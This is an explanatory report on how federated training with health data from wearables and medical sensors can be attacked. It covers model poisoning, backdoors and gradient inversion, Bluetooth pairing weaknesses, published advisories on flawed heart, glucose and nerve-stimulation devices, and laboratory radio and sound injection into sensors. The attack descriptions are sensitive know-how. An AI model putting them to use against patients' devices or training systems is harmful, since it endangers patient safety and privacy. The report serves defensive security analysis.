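# Security risks from medical devices, wearables and IoT sensors in federated health-data training

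## How medical sensors and wearables take part in federated training

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate participants. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed model to a central server. The server averages the models it receives and sends the result back to the participants. Google researchers McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) to learn from the photos and typed text on people's phones without copying them to a data centre.

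Health data seem a natural next use for federated training because a watch or chest sensor can record its wearer for weeks, and the recordings can reveal illness. Kapsecker and Jonas (2025) explain in *Cross-device federated unsupervised learning for the detection of anomalies* that a model should learn from many people because one trained on a single person with heart disease can come to treat the diseased signal as normal. The security problem is that the data come from equipment the training organiser neither owns nor can inspect: a battery-powered sensor, a short-range radio link and somebody's phone.

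A client is the machine that computes an update to the model. The update contains either changed weights (the model's adjustable numbers) or gradients, which give the direction and size of the adjustment to each weight. In one round, the server sends out the model, selected clients train it, and the server combines their updates.

### From a heartbeat to an update

*Privacy-preserving adaptive arrhythmia monitoring with wearable ECG* (Kartali, Koshtrevska and colleagues, 2026) presents Cardio-FL, a research prototype that covers the whole path from body to server. It uses a Movesense chest sensor and an Android phone. The sensor measures the electrocardiogram (ECG), the small voltage that the heart produces with every beat, and streams the signal to the phone over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), the low-power radio standard that most wearables use.

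The phone app then cleans the signal, cuts it into beats and turns each beat into 68 numbers that describe the shape of the wave and the timing between beats. It feeds these numbers into a very small neural network, with 5,575 weights, which also runs on the phone. The network has an encoder that compresses the beat, a classifier that labels it as normal or as one of two kinds of out-of-turn beat, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the beat from its compressed form.

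Heartbeats recorded at home have no labels from a doctor, so the training works without them. The app stores stretches of ECG while the wearer keeps still, and the phone later adjusts the encoder and decoder so that the rebuilt beats come closer to the recorded ones. It then sends the new encoder and decoder weights to the server through Flower, a software framework for federated learning. The full model's 5,575 weights would take up only about 22 kilobytes at four bytes each. The researchers trained the classifier beforehand and keep it fixed, which they say guards against noisy home data shifting the line between normal and abnormal beats. This protection is only partial, because the classifier works on the encoder's output, which changes when the encoder is updated.

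In this design, keeping raw data on the device means keeping them on the phone. Heartbeat data first reach the phone over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), so their privacy depends on BLE as much as on federated learning.

### The averaging rule

McMahan and colleagues call their rule federated averaging. Within a round, each selected client repeats a small correction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w; b)$$

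Here $w$ is the list of the model's weights and $b$ is a batch of the client's examples. The loss $\ell(w; b)$ measures how wrong the model is on that batch, $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The client makes $E$ passes over its data in batches of $B$ examples and returns its weights. The server then computes the next model:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

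Here $t$ is the round number, and $S_t$ is the group of clients the server picked at random for that round, a fraction $C$ of all $K$ clients. Client $k$ returns the weights $w_{t+1}^{k}$ and holds $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the group. A client with more examples has more influence on the average.

Suppose the model has a single weight, $w_t = 0.50$, the learning rate is 0.1, and each of three phones takes one step. Phone A holds 100 heartbeats and computes a gradient of 1.0, so it returns 0.50 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.40. Phone B holds 300 heartbeats, computes a gradient of −1.0 and returns 0.60. Phone C holds 600, computes −0.5 and returns 0.55. The server multiplies each returned value by that phone's share of the heartbeats and adds the results, 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.55, then sends the total out at the start of the next round.

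The server sent 0.50 and got 0.40 back, so it can calculate phone A's gradient exactly, and that gradient depends on A's data. (With many local steps, the difference combines many gradients, which makes this harder.) But the server cannot check what phone A reports. If A returns 5.40 instead of 0.40, the average jumps from 0.55 to 1.05, although A holds only a tenth of the data. If A returns the correct 0.40 but reports 9,100 heartbeats, its share rises to 91% and the average drops to 0.415. McMahan and colleagues wrote that their method still requires some trust in the server, and they placed clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work.

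Averaging whole networks can produce a poor model. The same researchers got a poor result when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights. When both networks started from the same weights and trained on separate sets of 600 images, the average did better than either network alone. Federated averaging therefore gives every selected client the same model at the start of a round, and anyone who enrols as a client gets a copy of it.

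Patients also differ from one another, so no single phone's heart recordings represent the whole group. This makes the data non-identical, or "non-IID". Genuine updates will therefore vary from patient to patient, which can make a false update harder to detect.

### When the sensor is too small to train

Training a network is much harder than running a finished one because the device has to keep every layer's intermediate results in memory, along with a gradient for each weight it changes. Rupaak, Khekare and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying energy and accuracy trade-offs of federated learning on wearable health devices* that wearables have as little as 8 kilobytes of working memory and typically less than 512 kilobytes, which is often too little to train even a basic network.

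Better-equipped watches can run neural networks. *Pixel Watch robust heart rate sensing from multipath PPG* (2026) describes a network with about 300,000 weights that runs on Google's Pixel Watch 2 and calculates heart rate once a second from light reflected from the wrist, but it was trained on 10,000 hours of recordings from 962 participants. Samsung's *From Biosignals to Health Insights* also reports a model that produces results in under a millisecond on a smartwatch-class processor, but that figure doesn't cover training.

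For small sensors, the client is usually the gateway, meaning the phone, bedside hub or home hub that links the sensor to the internet. Khan (2026), in *Federated Learning over Human-Body Communication for On-Body Edge Intelligence*, classifies the possible arrangements and says it is often better to stream features to a trusted hub than to run federated training among the sensors on one body. Designers who want the sensor itself to take part in training can reduce its share of the work in several ways.

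Split learning cuts the network in two at a chosen layer. The sensor computes the first few layers and sends the intermediate values to a phone or nearby server, which completes the calculation and measures the error. The phone or server then returns the gradient at the cut so that the sensor can update its own layers. This exchange takes place over the radio at every training step. The intermediate values come from the raw signal and can still carry private information about it, and Khan lists their leakage among the main difficulties of split learning. Keeping raw signals on the wearable is therefore not enough to establish full compliance with American and European privacy law, although Rupaak and colleagues say it is.

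A device can also freeze the early layers and train only the last one, which reduces both the computation and the size of the update. Kartali and colleagues instead freeze the classifier and train the layers around it. A sensor can also send compact statistics in place of weights, such as the average compressed form of each class of heartbeat, or the scores its local model gives to a set of reference examples. This lets devices with different networks train together, but someone has to supply the reference examples, and the scores can also leak information.

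Work on the smallest chips is at an early stage. *Towards Family-Grouped Hierarchical Federated Learning on Sub-5KB Models* (2026) proposes ECG models of under five kilobytes for wearables that report to a home hub. The macro-F1 score, which averages performance across all heartbeat classes and has a maximum of 1, was 0.483, a result the paper calls insufficient for diagnosis. The researchers had not yet run the model on the intended chip or designed a secure way to deliver model updates over the air.

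### A few hospitals or thousands of phones

The same averaging rule is used in two different kinds of federation, one made up of institutions and the other of devices. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes how the method spread from phones to institutions with far more computing power, and to connected devices with far less. In *Federated Learning for Human Activity Recognition*, Aouedi, Sacco and colleagues (2024) write that federations of institutions have roughly 2 to 100 clients, which are easy to identify and usually available. Boutros (2026) writes about this kind in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, where patient records are spread over many health systems that cannot easily pool them.

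Personal devices are much more numerous and have unstable connections, and Aouedi and colleagues describe them as less trusted. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only while charging on an unmetered wi-fi connection, and in only a few rounds a day. Ranjbaran, Consoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federated Artificial Intelligence approaches for wearables and health devices* that wearables also produce noisy signals and have tight energy limits.

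When five equally large hospitals train a model together, each accounts for 20% of the average. A single compromised hospital can therefore do great damage, but the others know its identity and can bind it by contract. Each of 10,000 equally active phones accounts for only 0.01%, so an attacker would need many phones or a way to exaggerate the influence of a few. The organiser may also be unable to reliably tell a patient's phone from a program that imitates one.

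### Where an attacker can stand

Poisoning means corrupting training with false data, false labels or manipulated updates. Phone A's report of 5.40 was a crude example. A backdoor is a type of poisoning that makes the model err only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, such as a particular ripple in an ECG, so testing the model on ordinary recordings will not reveal it.

Gradient inversion means reconstructing training data or labels from an update. McMahan and colleagues gave a simple example in which the non-zero gradients of one type of text model reveal exactly which words a user has entered. Membership inference means finding out whether a given person's data was used in training. If only patients with one disease took part, confirming that someone's data was included reveals their diagnosis.

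Which of these an attacker can attempt depends on where the attacker stands. The table assumes that the phone or hub is the client.

| Position | What the attacker can learn | What the attacker can change | Main consequence for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The wearer's readings, if the attacker controls the device; nothing, if the attacker only disturbs it from outside | Readings at their origin, before any encryption | Poisoning through false data |
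| Radio link between sensor and gateway | Readings, if encryption is missing or weak | Readings in transit, by blocking, replaying or replacing them where the link lacks protection | Poisoning through false or missing data |
| Gateway | Raw readings, any labels, the current model and the update | All of the client's data, its update and the number of examples it claims | Poisoning and backdoors; membership inference against other participants |
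| Server | The model and, without further protection, every client's update | The choice of clients, the averaging and the model that goes out | Gradient inversion and membership inference; a backdoor for every user |
| Fellow client | Its own data and the model in each round it joins | Its own data, update and claimed number of examples | Poisoning and backdoors; membership inference |

An attacker who enrolls their own device as a client and one who compromises a gateway can affect the model in similar ways, but the gateway attacker also gets a patient's raw recordings. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server learn only the sum of the updates, but it does not protect against false readings at the sensor. Ranjbaran and colleagues point out more generally that a system's algorithm can preserve privacy while its devices or communications remain exposed.

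### Who trains this way

No maker of wearables or medical devices appears to have announced in 2025 or 2026 that it trains a health model by federated learning. This is only weak evidence that none does, because companies don't have to publish their training methods. Google and Apple have both used federated learning outside health. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) lists Google's keyboard, voice assistant and messaging app among the products that use it. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues) describes how Apple trained a model for app selection on users' devices, and Apple (2026) includes federated learning among the topics of its latest privacy workshop.

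Companies' statements about their health models suggest that they train them on data collected from users. Google Research's *SensorFM* describes a model built on more than two billion hours of de-identified Fitbit and Pixel Watch signals from five million consenting people. MacRumors' *New Apple Watch AI Model Can Reveal Hidden Health Conditions* (2025) covers an Apple-backed model trained on records of how Apple Watch wearers move, sleep and exercise. In July 2026, Notebookcheck's *Medications, menstrual cycle, and more* reported that Samsung was asking users of its health app to let it train AI models on their data and let its employees access that data, and that it would delete the data of users who refused.

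There is more academic work, but most of it is simulation. Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, cite a 2024 review in which only 5.2% of healthcare studies involved real clinical application. Researchers often split one data set into pieces and treat each piece as a hospital. Santos and Keane propose a scale from 0 to 5 that puts such studies at level 1 and studies that first pool data from several sites at level 2. Real federation begins at level 3, where separate institutions keep their own data.

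Reviews of particular fields report a similar pattern. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* found that 6 of 68 studies were truly distributed. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies, which often relied on public data sets or simulated clients, but some linked real hospitals, including eight in a project on heart scans. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* covers 17 mental health studies, a few of which ran pilots on actual phones or embedded devices.

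Federated ECG studies often reuse the same few recordings. Kapsecker and Jonas list 16 earlier federated studies of ECG anomalies, and 13 of them used public data sets. Seven used the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which contains recordings from only 47 people. *A simulation study of differentially private federated learning with zero-trust policy screening*, from September 2026, divides the same database among 20 simulated medical devices. A study with better data can still simulate the federation. *Privacy and personalisation* uses the everyday walking patterns of people with Parkinson's disease and gives each participant a separate client, but all the clients ran on one machine.

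Such a machine has no sensor, radio link or gateway. A researcher can imitate false readings by editing the data set and measure how much they damage the model, but cannot learn whether anyone could have produced those readings on a real device. Kapsecker and Jonas came closer to a real deployment by training a model across 20 phones. The model caught 87% of abnormal beats (a sensitivity of 0.87), but they had loaded public recordings onto the phones as files, so no heartbeat data came from a sensor over a radio link. Kartali and colleagues use a live sensor and a radio link, but the 94.15% accuracy they report comes from offline tests on stored data.

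## What security advisories reveal about devices in use

Simulated federations leave out the sensor and the radio link, but security researchers examine both in products patients already use. When they find a flaw, they can report it to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which tries to contact the manufacturer and publishes an advisory. The advisory lists the affected versions, describes what an attacker could do, rates the severity out of 10 and includes any fix from the manufacturer.

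Between February 2025 and August 2026, CISA published advisories on flaws in a blood-pressure cuff, a heart monitor, a glucose meter and a nerve stimulator, all of which communicate over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE). It describes most of the flaws as "not exploitable remotely", which means an attacker can't exploit them over the internet and has to come within radio range.

### How pairing should work

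A BLE sensor regularly broadcasts a short message announcing itself, and a phone that recognises the message opens a connection. Neither step proves the identity of either device, because any radio can broadcast the same message. Security begins with pairing, when the two devices agree on a secret key that they then use to encrypt their packets. In the better pairing methods, the user also confirms that the right two devices are connected. Each encrypted packet carries a check code tied to a running count, so the phone can reject a packet that somebody has altered, or recorded and resent.

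*What You "Code" Is What We "Prove"* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that pairing is optional in Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE). A manufacturer can therefore sell a sensor that sends its readings to any phone that connects.

The choice of pairing method depends on whether each device has a screen or keypad. In Passkey Entry, one device shows a six-digit code and the user types it into the other. In Numeric Comparison, both devices show a number and the user confirms that they match. "Just Works" is for devices without a display and involves no check by the user. Devices can also exchange pairing data out of band, meaning over a separate channel such as the very short-range radio that contactless payment cards use.

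In the older form of pairing, the key for the connection comes from a temporary key, TK:

$$\text{STK} = \mathrm{AES}_{\text{TK}}(r)$$

Here STK is the short-term key that encrypts the connection, AES is a standard cipher, and $r$ combines two random numbers that the devices have sent each other unencrypted. TK is therefore the only secret. With Just Works, TK is zero, and the security company Bishop Fox warns that an eavesdropper can then easily calculate the short-term key. A six-digit passkey is not much better, since a computer can try all million possible values.

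Bluetooth 4.2 introduced a replacement called Secure Connections. Each device keeps one number private and sends the other a public value derived from it. Each then combines the value it receives with its own private number to get the same key. Someone who only listens can't get the key, but an impostor who takes part in the exchange still can if the devices use Just Works, which doesn't check which devices are pairing.

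A sensor can reject every pairing method that lacks a user check, but this protects the connection only if the phone also enforces secure pairing. *On the (In)security of Bluetooth Low Energy One-Way Secure Connections Only Mode* (2019) showed that Android could not do so at the time. An attacker could make the phone use an insecure method without the user noticing, and the attack worked against all 18 commercial products the researchers tested. They reported the flaws to Google, Apple and the Bluetooth standards body, which were working on them. *BLERP* (2026) covers attacks and defences for re-pairing, in which devices that have paired before pair again.

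Even correct pairing proves only that someone could complete the procedure. Yan and colleagues give the example of a smart lock that displays its passkey in public, where anyone who reads it can pair their own phone. They recommend a second layer of protection in the app. For example, the phone could send the sensor a fresh random number and accept its readings only if the sensor returns an answer that takes a secret key to compute.

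### Why small devices go without

CISA doesn't report why the manufacturers left these protections out, but hardware limits may be part of the reason. A chest strap has no display or keypad for a pairing code, so its maker has to choose between Just Works and some extra channel. The problem is worse for an implant, which the user cannot touch. *Plug-and-Play Quantum-Resistant BLE Pairing for Medical Implants via NFC Out-of-Band* (2026) therefore proposes pairing implants by near-field communication (NFC), the type of radio used for contactless payments.

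Battery life and cost also limit security. Lacava, Zottola and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Bluetooth Low Energy networking*, describe BLE as fast becoming the standard for devices with few resources, and on such devices every extra message uses energy. Adding a display or giving each unit its own secret key at the factory raises the price. A sensor built on a chip that predates Bluetooth 4.2 may not support Secure Connections, and its maker may be unable to add support without replacing the hardware.

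A sensor's limits don't fully excuse sending readings unencrypted. Bluetooth's Just Works pairing with Secure Connections needs no screen or keypad and would still stop a passive listener. The sensor's limits also don't explain weaknesses in the phone app, since a phone has a large screen and plenty of computing power. Yan and colleagues put much of the blame on developers who neglect to add protection.

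### Flaws in monitors, meters and stimulators

CISA's *Fourth Frontier Frontier X Mobile Application, Frontier X2* (2026) describes security failures in a body-worn heart monitor and its phone app. The monitor doesn't enforce pairing, so a stranger within radio range can read and change its settings, start or stop a recording, or make it unavailable. The app doesn't check that it has connected to a real monitor, so an attacker can imitate one and send a fabricated heart rate, breathing rate and strain score. CISA rates the severity at 8.8 and warns that altered readings could harm patients.

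According to CISA's *Apollo Pharmacy Blood Glucose Monitoring System APG-01 BT* (2026), the glucose meter, which is used in India, sends its measurements unencrypted, so anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can collect them. It also accepts only one connection at a time and doesn't restrict who can connect, so an attacker can keep the owner's phone out by staying connected. Both flaws have a severity score of 6.5, and CISA does not rate either as letting an attacker change readings.

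CISA's *Qardio Heart Health IOS and Android Application and QardioARM A100* describes three flaws in the QardioARM blood-pressure cuff and its app. An attacker could flood the cuff with measurement requests over its unencrypted connection, preventing it from connecting to a clinician's app. The other two flaws require physical access. One exposes login details in the iPhone app that open an engineering backdoor, and the other lets an attacker obtain and study the firmware, the software built into the device.

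The fourth device, the Pulsetto, stimulates the vagus nerve, which runs from the brain to the heart and other organs. CISA's *Pulsetto Vagus Nerve Stimulator Hidden Functionality* (2026) reports that its firmware responds, without authentication or encryption, to several undisclosed commands that the official app never sends. The advisory's summary, reproduced in Blue Goat Cyber's *Pulsetto Vagus Nerve Stimulator*, warns that an attacker could use the commands to disable electrical safety mechanisms or change the stimulation. The flaw is alarming for the wearer, but nothing in CISA's description suggests that it exposes health data.

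Two days after the Pulsetto record appeared, CISA issued an advisory on a brain-stimulation headset. The headset does check for a credential, but every unit accepts the same undocumented, built-in one, according to Blue Goat Cyber's *Flow Neuroscience FL-100*, which reproduces the advisory. Anyone who extracts the credential from one headset can use it on all the others.

Gateways also have flaws. The MyCareLink, a bedside monitor, collects data from a heart implant and forwards it to the clinic. CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* lists three weaknesses in all versions of two models: sensitive information stored without encryption, an empty password in a configuration file, and unsafe handling of incoming data. CISA warns that an attacker could compromise the system and manipulate how the monitor works. The first two weaknesses matter mainly when an attacker has physical access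 to the monitor.

### Flaws inherited from the chip

A manufacturer can also inherit a flaw from a supplier. Most buy a Bluetooth chip together with the software that runs its radio, so one mistake by the chip maker ends up in many unrelated products. The best-known example is SweynTooth, a family of flaws that researchers disclosed in 2020. The Bluetooth Low Energy software in several makers' chips mishandled unexpected messages, so an attacker in range could crash a device or, in some cases, bypass its security. The American Hospital Association's *FDA warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in medical devices* relayed a warning from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator, that pacemakers, glucose monitors and ultrasound equipment could be at risk. Some chip makers had already released patches, but device manufacturers were still working out which of their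 products contained the affected chips.

Researchers were still finding faults in Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) radio software five years after SweynTooth. *Bluetooth Low Energy Security Testing with Combinatorial Methods* (2025), by Schreiber, Leithner and colleagues, reports 19 distinct issues across 10 BLE devices running various firmware versions. Earlier testers had mostly sent random malformed messages, a method called fuzzing, which can miss faults by chance. Schreiber and colleagues instead generated messages that systematically cover combinations of input values. They confirmed older findings and added new ones. Most of the issues would let an attacker freeze a device indefinitely, according to SBA Research's *Combinatorial Security Testing for Bluetooth Low Energy accepted at USENIX ATC*. Ten devices are too few to estimate a failure rate.

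### From a device flaw to a training round

CISA's advisories do not discuss federated learning, and there is no public evidence that any of these manufacturers uses it. The effects described here are therefore inferences, based on the assumption that the paired phone is the client and trains on whatever readings its app accepts.

The Frontier X2 flaw would let an attacker feed false readings to an honest client. The phone runs the genuine app, computes its update correctly and sends it to the server over an encrypted connection, but some of the data came from an impostor. The phone would pass even if the server required cryptographic proof of its software. An attacker could get a similar result by physically disturbing a sensor, but the radio flaw makes that unnecessary.

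The size of the effect follows from the averaging rule. Suppose a fraction $f$ of client $k$'s readings are false and the client takes one training step on all its data. The averaged weight then moves from its correct value by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{n_k}{n}\,f\,(g_{\text{false}} - g_{\text{true}})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $n_k/n$ is the client's share of the examples, and $g_{\text{false}}$ and $g_{\text{true}}$ are the average gradients of the false and genuine readings. In the earlier example with three phones, phone B held 300 of the 1,000 heartbeats, its gradient was −1.0 and the average came to 0.55. If an impostor supplied 60 of B's 300 heartbeats and those had an average gradient of 4.0, the shift would be −0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 5 = −0.03, and the new average would be 0.52.

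This is much less than the damage from a compromised phone, which can report any weight. The attacker at the radio link can't write the update or falsify the number of examples directly, although a longer fake recording would increase both $f$ and $n_k$ (an hour at 70 beats per minute adds 4,200 heartbeats). CISA mentions fabricated heart and breathing rates, which are single numbers, but an attacker would need a convincing fake wave to mislead a model that learns from the full ECG wave.

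The attacker must also be within radio range, and in a federation of thousands of phones, reaching only one wearer barely changes the average. A care home or hospital ward would be a better target because many patients wear the same device model within range of one radio, and their false readings could all shift the trained model in the same direction.

An eavesdropper on the glucose meter would copy data on their way to the phone without affecting the training. The copy could help with membership inference, which tests whether a person's data were used in training and usually requires some of those data. The eavesdropper would already know that the person measures their glucose, but could also learn that the person took part in a particular study.

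The meter's other flaw, like the flooding of the blood-pressure cuff, would stop new readings from reaching the phone. The phone would then either drop out or keep training on old readings. If phone B dropped out, the average of the other two would be (100 × 0.40 + 600 × 0.55) / 700, or about 0.53. In this tiny federation, cutting off a phone's readings does nearly as much harm as feeding it false data. In a large one, losing a few random phones would hardly matter, since federated training is designed for clients to come and go. Losing a particular group would be worse. If an attacker blocked the cuffs in one clinic, the model would learn less about that clinic's patients, and the organiser could easily mistake the gap for ordinary bad connections.

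The nerve stimulator doesn't fit any of these patterns well. Its hidden commands would matter to training only if the model learned how wearers respond to stimulation. An attacker could then use them to change the stimulation while the app kept recording the old setting. A heart monitor would still measure the wearer's pulse correctly, but the phone would train on that reading paired with the wrong stimulation setting.

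A compromised gateway would be the most damaging case. If a bedside monitor like the MyCareLink were the client, an attacker who controlled it would control the model update as well as the readings. The attacker would still have to take over each monitor separately, unless the weakness could be exploited remotely.

### How common the flaws are, and who has used them

Advisories can't show how common these flaws are. CISA learns of a flaw only if someone examines the product and reports it, so a device without an advisory may be secure or may have flaws that nobody has reported. One person, A.C. Buglione, reported both stimulator flaws in August 2026, and they might otherwise have gone unnoticed. More people may soon be testing devices for such flaws. Gress, Schreiter and colleagues published a survey of BLE attacks and testing tools in 2026 with medical devices in mind, and Laskov (2026),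 in *Cheat sheet on BLE cybersecurity attacks and tools for hackers*, recommends it to anyone starting research in the area. A rise in advisories could therefore result from more testing rather than worse devices.

Yan and colleagues collected 1,050 Android apps that communicate over BLE and used a large language model to translate the relevant code into a formal description. A separate program then checked this description for encryption, authentication, and fresh random numbers that block the replay of old messages. Only 107 apps (10.2%) had all three, while 566 (53.9%) had none. The researchers manually checked 100 of the apps flagged as insecure and confirmed all 100 verdicts.

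Among medical apps, 60.6% had none of the three protections and 12.1% had all of them. Yan and colleagues describe medical apps as relatively well protected, but their figures better support that description for health and lifestyle apps, 23.1% of which had all three. The medical percentages are consistent with a sample of only 33 apps, which is too few to tell whether medical apps are worse than average. The researchers also tested a blood-pressure monitor and found that it sent its readings, pulse rates and timestamps unencrypted.

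These figures describe protection that developers added in the app. An app without it may still be safe from eavesdropping if the phone and sensor have paired properly and encrypt the radio link. The researchers also excluded apps whose developers had scrambled the code to prevent copying. The 53.9% is therefore not the share of BLE devices whose data an outsider can read.

There is even less evidence of real attacks. CISA states that it had received no reports of public exploitation of the heart monitor, the glucose meter or the blood-pressure cuff when it published its advisories. OpenCVE's *Pulsetto Vagus Nerve Stimulator Hidden Functionality* (2026) shows that the Pulsetto flaw was not in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The catalogue consists largely of flaws in ordinary computing products. All 31 additions listed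 in Hive Pro's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalog April 2026* (2026) concern products such as office software, servers and network equipment.

In 2023 CISA added to the catalogue several conference camera flaws that an attacker could exploit over BLE. It removed them that October because of "insufficient evidence", according to Tenable's *CISA Adds Vulnerabilities Exploitable Via Bluetooth to KEV* (2023). SecurityWeek reported that the manufacturer did not seem to know of any attacks.

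The lack of confirmed cases is only slightly reassuring, because attacks from near a device are hard to detect. Someone who intercepts a glucose meter's wireless signal from the next room leaves no trace in the company's server logs, whereas an attack over the internet often leaves one. If an attacker stops a blood pressure cuff from connecting, the patient will probably assume the cuff is faulty.

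### Patching devices that patients already own

An advisory records what the manufacturer offered on the day of publication. In three of these five cases, CISA got no answer at all.

| Device | Date of advisory or record | Affected versions | Manufacturer's response by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| QardioARM blood-pressure cuff | 13 February 2025 | All | None |
| Frontier X2 heart monitor | 28 May 2026 | All monitors; Android app before 15.0.0, iPhone app before 25.0.0 | Working on a fix |
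| Apollo APG-01 BT glucose meter | 18 June 2026 | One firmware version | None |
| Pulsetto nerve stimulator | 11 August 2026 | All | None |
| Flow FL-100 headset | 13 August 2026 | FL-100 under the Flow and Halo brands | Firmware update through the app |

Where there is no patch, users have only workarounds. CISA advises owners of the blood-pressure cuff to turn Bluetooth off when they aren't using it and to avoid using it in public. Owners of the heart monitor should connect it to the app before they start an activity, because it accepts only one app at a time. Strangers then can't connect until the owner's app disconnects, but the monitor still doesn't require pairing.

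The version numbers for the heart monitor suggest that the newer phone apps may already contain a fix, although CISA says only that the company is working on one. Apps are easier to fix than firmware because a phone can update them from an app store, while new firmware has to be sent over the radio link to a sensor that may be unused and have a flat battery. Even so, more than 60% of the apps for which Yan and colleagues had several versions showed no improvement in BLE security over time.

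Patching can take months even when the manufacturer responds. Medtronic (2025) disclosed the flaws in its MyCareLink bedside monitor on 24 July 2025 and released the final updates on 7 May 2026, more than nine months later. The updates install automatically, but only on monitors that are plugged in and online. Also on 7 May, CISA (2026) revised both its 2025 advisory and a 2018 advisory on the same product, which suggests that some of the work concerned flaws nearly eight years old.

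None of these documents gives the number of devices that have received a fix, and a training organiser would have no easy way to find out. The server communicates with phones and normally receives no information about the sensors connected to them. It could require each phone to report its sensor's firmware version and exclude phones whose sensors have known flaws, but an impostor that can imitate a heart monitor could presumably also report the version number of firmware without those flaws.

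## Laboratory tests of false and faulty sensor signals

Proper pairing between a phone and a heart monitor lets the phone reject readings from an impostor, but it doesn't protect against false readings from the genuine monitor. Signal injection uses physical means, such as sound, radio waves or light, to make a sensor report a false reading. Researchers have done this in the laboratory to heart monitors, step counters and smartwatches. Sensors also go wrong without an attacker, for example when a strap slips or the wearer starts to run. If the phone trains a model on its own readings, these errors become part of the training data too.

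### How a false signal gets in

A sensor turns something physical, such as the heart's voltage or the movement of a wrist, into a small electrical signal. An amplifier enlarges the signal, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, and a converter samples the result at regular intervals and turns each sample into a number. *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) identifies the wiring before the amplifier as the weak point. Any wire there can act as an antenna, and because a heart signal at that stage measures only about a thousandth of a volt, a transmitter can drown it out by adding a few thousandths of a volt. Digital circuits are much harder to disturb because they work at several volts.

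A radio wave oscillates far faster than a heartbeat, so a good filter should remove it. An attacker can sometimes get around this by making the strength of the fast wave rise and fall in the shape of a slow one, as AM radio does with speech. Real amplifiers are slightly imperfect, and their output includes a small squared term:

$$v_{\text{out}} = A\,v_{\text{in}} + B\,v_{\text{in}}^2$$

Here $A$ is the normal amplification and $B$ the size of the imperfection. Suppose the wave reaching the wire is $v_{\text{in}} = (1 + m(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t)$, where $m(t)$ is the false signal and $f_c$ the frequency of the radio wave. Squaring it produces some very fast terms, which the filter removes, and a slow part:

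$$\tfrac{B}{2}\left(1 + 2m(t) + m(t)^2\right)$$

This contains $m(t)$ itself. The filter lets it through because it has the same frequencies as a genuine signal.

Encryption and signatures do not prevent false readings, because the device applies them after the converter has produced the reading. A signature shows only which device sent the reading and that nobody altered it afterwards, so a false reading can have a valid signature. Remote attestation, a device's cryptographic proof of which software it is running, also cannot show that a reading is true. An app could reject impossible heart rates, but this would not catch a forged rate of 66 beats per minute, which is normal.

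### Radio interference with heart devices

Foo Kune and colleagues connected an external ECG machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. They then transmitted an imitation heartbeat from an antenna within 5 cm of two of the machine's leads, which they had left unconnected. After a minute or two, the machine reported a pulse of 66.

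This arrangement made the attack easy because the loose leads picked up the signal well and the antenna was almost touching them. The AM method failed on the ECG machine, which showed no sign of signals above 1 MHz, so the researchers had to transmit at the slow frequencies of the heart. That takes more power or a shorter distance. The AM method did work from up to 1 to 2 metres away, with less than a tenth of a watt, on microphones in a Bluetooth headset and webcams, which lacked filters against such signals.

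The researchers also tested a pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators, using an amplifier with an output of about 10 watts. They tried to make the devices stop pacing the heart or deliver an unnecessary shock.

| Surroundings | Distance at which pacing stopped | Distance at which a shock occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Open air | 0.68 to 1.57 m, all four devices | 1.67 m, one of three defibrillators |
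| Device and leads under salt water | No effect | No effect |
| Only the lead tips in salt water | 3 and 5 cm, two devices | Not reported |
| Artificial human body | Up to 8 cm, one device | Not reported |

The open-air distances greatly overstate the danger to a patient with an implant, because the salt-water tests better imitate the body. Foo Kune and colleagues saw no urgent public health risk, and Tech Briefs' *Improving the Security of Sensors in Implantable Medical Devices* reports that they knew of no case in which a hacker had corrupted an implanted heart device. Chest straps and watches lack the body's shielding, so the open-air results may be a better guide for wearables, although the researchers didn't test a wearable heart monitor.

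### Sound and motion sensors

An accelerometer measures movement with a tiny weight on springs. When the device moves, the weight shifts, and the sensor converts the shift into a voltage. Sound also pushes on the weight, and a tone at the springs' natural frequency can shake it hard enough to register as movement.

In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues tested two units each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They fixed the sensors to a table in a soundproof chamber, hung a speaker 10 cm above them and played tones from 2 to 30 kHz at about 110 decibels. Of the 20 models, 15 produced readings that fluctuated as if the sensor were vibrating, and 13 produced a steady false acceleration. The three models that showed no effect were all made for cars. One model that showed both effects is typically used in pacemakers and nerve stimulators, but the researchers tested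 the bare sensor, not an implant.

The fluctuating readings occurred when filters let the tone through to a converter that sampled too slowly to follow it. If the tone completes a whole number of cycles between samples, the converter samples it at the same point in its cycle every time and records a constant acceleration. An attacker can use this to control the output for a few seconds, or for up to 30 seconds on some sensors. The steady readings occurred when the shaking overloaded the amplifier, which cut off the peaks of the signal unevenly and left a constant offset. This gave the attacker control for as long as the sound lasted. The researchers used both methods to make sensors trace the word "WALNUT" in their output.

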